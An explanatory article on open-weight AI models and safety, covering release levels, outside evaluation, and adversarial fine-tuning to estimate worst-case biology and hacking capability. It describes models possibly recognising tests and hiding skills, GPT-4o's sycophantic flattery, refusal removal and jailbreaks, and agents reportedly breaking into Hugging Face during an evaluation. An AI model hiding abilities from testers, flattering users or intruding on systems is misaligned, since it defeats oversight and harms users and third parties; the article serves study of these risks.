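# Open-source AI and safety standards

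## What an open AI model is, and what changes when its weights are published

An open AI model is one that its developer has published so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. Most well-known AI products don't allow this. ChatGPT, for example, runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and its users can't download the model behind it. OpenAI has also published models for download, as have Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, usually through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

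The practice of publishing AI models comes from academic research and open-source software, where programmers publish their code and strangers find faults in it. AI developers who publish their models argue that outsiders can find faults in them in the same way. Critics respond that most of the controls developers use to prevent harm no longer apply once a model is downloaded, and that nobody can recall the copies.

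### Weights, and the work that developers do on them

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with a fixed set of other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time over an enormous quantity of text until the predictions improve. The layout of the calculation is called the model's architecture, and the weights determine what the calculation does within that layout.

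OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train. (A model card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, uses, limits and test results.) OpenAI stored most of those weights at about four bits each, so the model takes up about 65 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary memory stick and is much faster and cheaper to copy than to train.

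Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills. Developers do this before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes the models behind ChatGPT, first on examples of ideal answers and then by scoring the model's own answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anyone who has the weights can do the same with their own examples and scores.

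An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of mathematics problems or a set of questions about suicide with a standard for acceptable answers. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures. A developer may do this in-house, hire outsiders, or open it to the public. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced a $500,000 prize fund for people who found new safety problems in the two models.

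Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers build some into the weights by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model returns. The rest are part of running a service, where staff can look for abuse, limit how much a customer uses the model and close accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* groups safeguards in a similar way. Only the safeguards in the weights are sure to be included in a download. A developer can supply filters with the model, but the user decides whether to switch them on, and OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that some businesses will have to add their own protections to match those in its hosted products.

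### Open-weight and open-source models

People often call any downloadable model "open source". In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object that the label overstates how much most developers disclose, because many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code. The more exact term for a model whose weights anyone can download is "open-weight", whatever else the developer has published.

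The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, an AI system is open source if people may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights and other parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

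The last requirement was the contested one, because some participants in the drafting wanted developers to publish all the training data. The Open Source Initiative replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since developers may lawfully train on some data, such as medical records, that they may not lawfully share. Developers must publish the data they are free to share and describe the rest in detail.

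When volunteers tried out the definition on existing models, OLMo, a language model from the research institute AI2, met it. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. The organisation stresses that these results are not certifications. Gpt-oss-120b, which came later, is only an open-weight model by the same criteria. Its Apache 2.0 licence is a standard open-source licence, but its model card describes the training data in three sentences, which is too little information for anyone to rebuild the model.

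*The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the Linux Foundation's AI branch, LF AI & Data, instead grades openness in three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a summary of the data, all under open licences. Class II, "Open Tooling Model", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, together with the evaluation data. Class I, "Open Science Model", also requires the training datasets, the code that prepared them and weights from intermediate stages of training. Gpt-oss-120b belongs around Class III, though its account of the data is thin even for that class. OLMo is closer to Class I. The Open Source Initiative's definition is stricter than Class II because it requires the code that processed the data, but looser than Class I because it allows some data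 to remain unshared.

Neither scheme is a safety standard. The Open Source Initiative says that responsible development is a separate conversation, and a licence that forbade harmful uses would fail its test, because users must be free to run the system for any purpose. The schemes still matter for safety, because different uses of a model require different components. The weights are nearly all that someone needs to use a model, adapt it or strip out its refusals, but finding out why it behaves as it does, or what dangerous material it learned from, also requires the data and code. With an open-weight release, the developer therefore gives up most of its control, while outside examiners get only part of what they would like to have.

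### Release as a range of options

A developer can publish everything, nothing, or something in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems announced from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or look at outputs that the developer has picked | DeepMind's Gopher |
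| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as the developer widens access over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type in requests and read the results on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own programs to the model, sometimes fine-tune it, under the developer's eye | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Copy, run and change the weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, with the training data and code as well | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

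As a system becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study it more easily, but the developer has a harder time controlling the risks. A release can also combine levels of openness. In 2019, OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 of increasing size over nine months and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI planned a similar staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked twelve days later. A developer can also let only approved people download the weights, though Solaiman considers this an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share files with one another.

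People who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates the two and divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, software and interfaces) and utility (for instance, whether the model works in the user's language). By its figures, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, even with the model compressed to half its original precision. A university group might well have found it easier to study a closed model through a cheap hosted service than an open model it could not afford to run.

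Cost also keeps out some malicious users, though it is hard to say how many. Renting chips by the hour avoids the upfront cost of buying them, and capable models now need less hardware than they used to. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and a smaller version runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, which concentrates the danger of misuse among well-resourced actors. That reduces the number of people to worry about, but it is a much weaker reason to worry less, because well-resourced actors are also the ones best able to do serious damage.

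### What changes once the weights are out

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) traces most of the difficulty of managing risks from open-weight models to a few properties of published weights.

Anyone can modify published weights. Users of a closed model can try to get around its safeguards with cleverly worded requests, but users who have the weights can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses, or teach it something its developer left out. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals without the user noticing.

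Nobody can centrally monitor how open-weight models are used. The provider of a hosted model sees every request, can look for patterns of abuse and can cut off a customer, but no provider has such a record when people run a model on their own computers. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can monitor those customers, but not people who run the model elsewhere. OpenAI has no gpt-oss traffic of its own to monitor, because it does not serve the two models through ChatGPT or its API. Licence terms are a poor substitute for monitoring. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence explicitly prohibited.

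Nobody can recall published weights. A developer can delete the official download page, but existing copies keep working. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks deletion is worth doing because it slows the spread, as does offering a safer replacement. Fixes are also harder to distribute. The host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, whereas, as Tse and colleagues note, a fix to an open-weight model helps only where the people running it install it. Irreversibility also affects the timing of the decision, because a developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later but cannot undo a release.

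Casper and colleagues illustrate the point with two releases from the same company in the same year. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts at 500 million users a week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could not have withdrawn this model if a similar fault had turned up. It had acknowledged in the model card that after release it could neither add protections nor revoke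 access.

The comparison is fair, with two qualifications. First, most users would be glad to lose sycophancy, and with an open-weight model they could fine-tune it away or go back to an older copy without waiting for the developer. Irreversibility matters most when the problem is a dangerous ability that some users want to keep. Second, open weights make tests easier to repeat. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance, so a researcher who tested GPT-4o on the Wednesday and again on the Saturday would have been testing two different models under one name. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b stays the same until its owner changes it, so another laboratory can repeat the test on identical weights years later.

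Before the April launch, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, and both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It discovered its mistake from real use and could still undo it. A developer who publishes weights also learns from real use, but by then cannot take them back. That developer therefore has to rely more on testing before release than the developer of a closed model, who can also fix problems afterwards.

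### What a safety standard is

Most existing safety standards assume that the developer can still act after releasing a model. "Standard" here can mean a law, a technical standard or a developer's own rule. Authorities can enforce a law, such as the European Union's AI Act. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out how to do a job properly, such as IEC/ISO 31010 on risk assessment techniques, which Tse and colleagues draw on. A developer's own rule binds only the company that wrote it, for as long as the company keeps it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets thresholds for dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and the company tested gpt-oss-120b against them before publishing the model.

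Tse and colleagues adapted an existing risk framework to open-weight models and found that many of its procedures depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had found that the industry shared no standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights, so one company could freely release a model that another would have judged too dangerous. A year later, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

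Any such threshold depends on measuring a model's risk, which openness makes easier in one way and harder in another. Outsiders who hold the weights can run tests that no hosted service would allow, and can check the developer's claims against their own results. But both they and the developer must also estimate the risk of every version that someone else might make from those weights. Does openness, on balance, make a model's risk easier or harder to measure, and what should a developer or a government require before the weights are published?

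## How published weights help outsiders check a model

In October 2023, Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated an open letter, signed by more than 1,800 people, arguing that for AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". In November 2024, they brought over 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which presents the convening's results, argues that openness can make AI safer because outsiders can examine a model, correct its faults where they use it, and judge it by the standards of more than one culture.

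One of their examples is representation engineering, a way of reading and adjusting a model's internal workings, which they credit with an 18% improvement on a standard test of truthfulness. Another is that a business running its own copy of a model avoids unexpected updates. They also draw on computer security, where many specialists think that publishing tools helps defenders more than attackers. That argument depends partly on attackers getting the tools anyway, which is separate from whether openness helps anyone measure risk.

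The argument that published weights improve safety by letting outsiders measure models depends on four conditions. Published weights must give outsiders access that they lack with closed models, people with the right skills must use that access, their findings must be sound enough for others to repeat, and somebody must act on those findings. François and colleagues assert most of this rather than test it, and the co-authors include staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. Other sources offer much stronger evidence that outsiders gain access than that anyone acts on what they find.

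### Looking inside the model

Testing a model through an ordinary hosted service means sending it text and getting text back, while a tester who has the weights can also follow the calculation. Each layer of the model turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The calculation ends with logits, which are raw scores for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The tester can also compute gradients, which show how the output would change if a particular weight or input changed slightly, and use them to search for inputs that defeat a safeguard.

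Even the logits alone help a tester measure how well a model filters harmful messages. The model gives each message a score, and whoever runs the filter chooses the score above which to block. A tester who can see the scores can work out, for every cut-off, what share of the harmful messages the filter would catch and what share of the blocked messages would be harmful. François and colleagues point out that outsiders couldn't calculate this for GPT-4 or Microsoft's Azure service, because neither returned the necessary scores.

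Activations are most useful when a model's answers might mislead the tester. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". A model with this ability might hide a dangerous skill during a test and show it later. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the ability in the activations of 15 models, which range from 270 million to 70 billion weights.

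The researchers started with 203 prompts, some resembling a test and others resembling normal use, or "deployment". They ran these through each model and recorded the activations at every layer. For each layer they then calculated a direction:

v = (m_test − m_deployment) / ‖m_test − m_deployment‖

Here m_test is the average of the activations for the test prompts, m_deployment is the average for the deployment prompts, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of one. To use v as a probe, the researchers took 400 further prompts, already labelled as test or deployment, and measured how strongly the activations for each one pointed along v. If the probe works, test prompts should score higher. Its accuracy is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better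 than guessing. The researchers recorded how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer of each model, and found that this distance grew with model size along a power law, so that each doubling in size multiplied the distance by about the same factor.

The power law is tentative. The researchers picked each model's best layer using the same prompts on which they reported its score. Larger models usually have more layers to pick from, so this would raise their scores somewhat even if nothing else differed. The researchers also left Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, out of the main analysis. More fundamentally, a probe can show that information about the test is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to behave differently.

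Still, outsiders could run this experiment without special access from any developer, and anyone who doubts the result can download the same models and try a different way of choosing the layer. The study lists as a limitation that nobody outside the companies can check whether the pattern continues in the most advanced closed models.

### Who does the checking

Outsiders may not test a model even when its weights are published. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked up eight leading models on HELM Safety, a set of five safety tests from Stanford. As of November 2025, HELM had results for four closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and for two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's R1. It had none for GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, although anyone could have downloaded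 it and run the tests.

There are so many published models that skilled testers can examine only a tiny fraction in any depth. François and colleagues cite a count of 1.57 million generative AI model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2024, up from 160,000 in January 2023. Testers also lack some of the tools they need. François and colleagues found few safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, and they say existing safety tools often duplicate one another or fail to work together.

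Some inspection also depends on further help from the developer. Google DeepMind, for example, published Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. These small additional networks split a model's activations into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Outsiders could train their own, but publishing them saves other research groups the work.

Access to a model's weights helps outsiders most when the model is already important enough for a government or a specialist firm to spend time on it. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (Yucesoy and Erdogan, 2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned and published in July 2026, claims that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". This is probably fair for less prominent models but too strong for the best-known ones. For example, Z.ai released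 GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed an assessment of it by 8 July (CAISI, 2026).

### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which could help with medicine or with weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by just a few months on these tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

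The refusals made Claude's abilities harder to measure, because a tester can't tell whether a model could have done a task it refused. Counting refusals as failures would have made Claude look less capable than it was, and excluding them would have left SaferAI with too few results to compare. GLM-5.2 attempted everything, so its score reflects what it could do under the test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes the institute's tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards", although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

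GLM-5.2 was easy to measure mainly because it rarely refused, and a company could train a hosted model to refuse just as rarely. Anthropic could also have given SaferAI a version of Claude with fewer safeguards. But published weights let testers train the refusals away themselves and test the modified model without the developer's agreement.

The result is worrying but narrow evidence about safety. The Next Web doesn't report how many tasks SaferAI set, so the result doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would respond to other dangerous requests. A high refusal rate doesn't make a model secure either, because counting refusals of plain requests misses jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get around a model's refusals. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini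 3.1 Pro, both closed models.

Refusals can also hinder people defending themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking evaluation. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. This single incident is little evidence of whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model that never refuses.

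### Repeating a result

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. The security firm Irregular reached a similar conclusion using its own tests. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack, but it solved none of the challenges in two of Irregular's harder test suites, which require long chains of steps.

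When two groups reach similar results with different tests, we have good reason to believe the results. But both groups also placed closed models on the same scale, so outsiders can cross-check results this way without published weights. Published weights allow a stricter check, because outsiders can repeat a test on an identical copy of the model.

Researchers don't always take advantage of published weights. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, tested whether four models were less factually accurate about some countries than others. He chose open-weight models because their fixed weights would let others replicate the study. But he collected all 35,880 answers through hosted services, and someone who repeated the study through the same services might not be testing the same models. Some early questions to Llama 4 Maverick went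 to a different host from the rest. Some questions to Qwen3 went to an endpoint whose name suggests a later version of the model, though Hung describes the weights as the same. For Mistral Large 3, he used an address that always points to the latest version, so it may lead to a different model in future. The models have between 235 and 675 billion weights, which helps explain why a researcher might prefer to rent access.

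Identical weights can perform differently from one host to another. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times at each of several hosting companies. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the first results and an update from 20 August.

| Host | First results | 20 August |
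|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

On a competition with 30 questions, 93.3% is 28 right answers and 36.7% is 11. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its low score. Azure's problem came from an old version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, which did not apply the setting for how much the model reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis had asked for high effort and got medium.

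These were mathematics scores, but the same kind of fault could affect a safety evaluation. A tester who used Azure that week could have underestimated what gpt-oss-120b could do, and therefore the danger of misuse. Testers who run the weights locally avoid a host's mistakes but can still make their own. The evaluation-awareness researchers tested the smaller gpt-oss-20b with three chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The default template gave a much stronger signal than the other two. To be repeatable, a study therefore has to specify the software, settings, template and numerical precision as well as the weights.

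Shared test software makes these checks easier. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute published Inspect, a free framework for building and running evaluations, and the research group EleutherAI maintains another widely used package. Two laboratories that use the same package can at least ask the questions and score the answers in the same way. OpenAI also published a compatibility test that hosts can run to check whether they have set up gpt-oss correctly.

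Even when tests are scored consistently, evaluators must choose which score to report. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a set of tests for the risks covered by the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, with higher scores apparently meaning safer behaviour. GLM-5.2 averaged 79.7, but its worst-case score was 58.0. DeepSeek's R1 had a similar gap on HELM Safety, where it averaged 0.87 out of 1 across the five tests but scored 0.47 on HarmBench, which measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. The lower scores are usually more informative about misuse, because attackers look for requests that work.

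### What the weights don't show

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many test questions also end up. A model that has seen the questions, or close copies of them, may get a high score without the skill the test is supposed to measure. Evaluators call this contamination. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and found that contamination is one of several recurring reasons to be cautious about scores. Another is that the best models often score too close together for a test to separate them, as they did on 29 of the 60 widely used benchmarks in one analysis they cite. Bean and colleagues, whom they also cite, reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

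GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test can matter. Z.ai claimed that the model was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself, which the model could not have seen in training.

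Contamination could explain the difference, but so could a test that required different skills, and the weights don't show which explanation is right. An outsider who had the training data could search it for the questions in the public tests. Without the data, an outsider can use statistical methods to guess from a model's responses whether it has seen a passage before, but these give weaker evidence. The evaluation-awareness researchers suspected contamination in Qwen, partly because of earlier reports, but didn't have the training data to confirm it.

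Even the date when a model's training data ends can be uncertain. Hung needed to avoid asking models about years that their training data didn't cover, since a wrong answer about those years wouldn't be evidence of bias. For Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3, he could only estimate when the data ended. The weights let him ask the models as many questions as he liked, but came with no reliable record of the training data.

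Outsiders can't repeat CAISI's result without its test questions, so they have to trust CAISI if it keeps the questions private. But if CAISI published them, they might enter the next model's training data and contaminate the test. LiveBench, a benchmark that Ulurmak and Kurban discuss, reduces contamination by drawing on recent material that older models can't have seen. Somebody has to keep writing new questions for this to work on new models.

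### Getting a fix to users

After Artificial Analysis published its results for gpt-oss-120b, Microsoft corrected the fault at Azure, and Groq's score also rose to match the best. Outside testing had led to a quick improvement, but each host had to make its own correction, and on 20 August Amazon's score was still low. These companies also had paying customers and a public ranking to worry about, whereas someone running a faulty copy on a private computer might never hear about the problem.

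A safety fix, too, helps only where users install it. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in an open-weight model and the developer responds by training a safer version. Careful users will probably switch, but someone who wants to use the jailbreak has a reason to keep the old version, so the fix is least likely to reach the people it is meant to stop. The provider of a closed model doesn't have this problem, although it still may not fix the jailbreak.

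Openness allows people other than the developer to provide fixes, which François and colleagues call decentralised mitigation. The French company Mistral, for instance, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images according to rules written in plain language. A school or business can put such a filter around any model it runs, without waiting for the original developer. This protects organisations that choose to use a filter, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse.

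Outside findings about deliberate misuse can do the most good before the weights are published, or by influencing the next model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework for it, according to The Next Web, and did not answer TechCrunch's questions. The company was more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Testers who depend on the public download would have had to wait until the weights were out, too late for their findings to affect the decision to publish.

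### Vetted access to closed models

If the benefit of openness is better scrutiny, a developer could provide much of that benefit by letting selected outsiders examine a closed model in depth. The European Union's code of practice already requires this of companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), these companies must have qualified, independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, logits and the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

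Such access doesn't require making the weights public. With it, SaferAI could probably have finished its hacking benchmark on Claude, and researchers could look for evaluation awareness in the most advanced closed models. Evaluators could also do this work before release, while the company can still change the model or decide not to release it. The company could also show them the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private.

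Vetted access depends on the company's cooperation, which is its main weakness. The code excuses a company from outside evaluation if it can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it makes reasonable efforts to find evaluators and fails. Evaluators must also follow strict confidentiality rules, which may limit what they can publish. Researchers whom no company has selected can't repeat the evaluators' work, and later questions may go unanswered if the company has retired the model. With open weights, a graduate student who distrusts an official evaluation can check it without permission, if the model is small enough to run.

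Özcan and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, with developers opening a model further only as risk assessments show that this is safe. Vetted evaluators would examine the riskiest models closely, and the public would get the weights of those that passed. If a model never passed, the public could not repeat the evaluators' work and would have to rely on a small group that the developer had agreed to let in.

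## Testing what a published model can be turned into

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, and the result may behave very differently from the model its developer tested. Tampering changes the model itself, through fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights or changes to the activations while the model runs, whereas a jailbreak changes only the prompt. People tamper with models to remove safeguards, to add harmful skills, or both.

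### Why testing the published model isn't enough

Most tests of dangerous abilities give the published model questions or tasks and score its responses. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains why the worst behaviour found this way is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers can't try every input, because there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. A prompt that nobody thought to test may therefore produce a harmful answer. This is true of closed models too, but with an open-weight model an attacker can also change the weights, which testing with prompts alone doesn't cover.

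A worst-case evaluation therefore tests a model after a capable adversary has modified it. Let M be the published model, S its score on some test of dangerous ability, and B a budget of money, data and skill. The worst-case capability is the highest score that any modification within the budget can reach:

C(B) = max S(m(M)), over every modification m that costs no more than B

The safety gap is the difference between that score and the published model's score:

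G(B) = C(B) − S(M)

Any budget allows leaving the model unmodified, so the gap can't be negative, and a larger budget can only widen it or leave it the same. Nobody can calculate C(B) exactly, because that would mean trying every modification. Testers instead try a few that they expect to work well. The best score they get is still a lower bound on C(B), but often a much higher one than the published model's score.

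Few developers have reported such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025) found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed, and no published safety evaluations from DeepSeek at all. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

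### How OpenAI modified gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. The results contributed to the company's decision to release the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but the researchers thought the model was far from the framework's "High" threshold in that area and that a little more training wouldn't bring it much closer. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

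The researchers imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate it, OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few real adversaries could match.

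OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and the resulting version refused close to 0% of them while keeping its general abilities. OpenAI also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with the help of a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. It kept the modified weights private and described the training only in outline, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, though they can run their own attacks on the published weights.

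For comparison, the researchers tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also tested o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both fields. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent an attacker who had bypassed its safeguards.

### What the modified models could do

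The table compares the biology version of gpt-oss-120b with human experts and with o3 on OpenAI's four main biology tests. Some details come from OpenAI's model card, which used the release version of the model, while the study used a nearly finished version.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Modified model against experts | Modified model against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
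| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about things specialists know but rarely write down | 80% | Below | One point above in the study, below in the model card |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The expert scores are calculated in different ways. On the tacit knowledge test, 80% is the score for the experts' most common answer to each question. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model scored higher than that. On TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

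SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In OpenAI's own tests, it matched or slightly beat the best of the three open-weight models, except on TroubleshootingBench, where it was clearly ahead. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the other open-weight models, so the study underestimates how capable an adversary could make them.

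OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. It then tested the model on professional-level challenges kept out of the training. The modified model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI also gave the models five longer exercises on simulated computer networks, and every model scored zero without hints. The study implies that hints led to some successes, but the model card reports none even with hints.

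A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. A real attacker might try many more times, so the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, every attempt is independent, and a smaller α means extra attempts help less. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

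Training helped little with hacking, partly because the published model never refused the hacking tests, so OpenAI had no refusals to remove. The browser was almost useless. In most of its failures, the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, and training on hacking did little to fix these general weaknesses. The training challenges also included no unknown flaws in real software, and a better-equipped attacker might have got further.

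This reassuring result applies to gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Less than a year later, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. GLM-5.2 has a different starting point, so it would need its own worst-case evaluation.

### A worked example of the safety gap

On Gryphon Free Response, the published gpt-oss-120b scored 0, because it refused to answer. Experts scored about 20%, and the modified model beat them. The safety gap was therefore:

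G(B) > 20 − 0 = 20 percentage points

B is the budget of OpenAI's imagined adversary. A tester who relied on the published model's score would have recorded no ability in a model that could outscore experts on the same questions.

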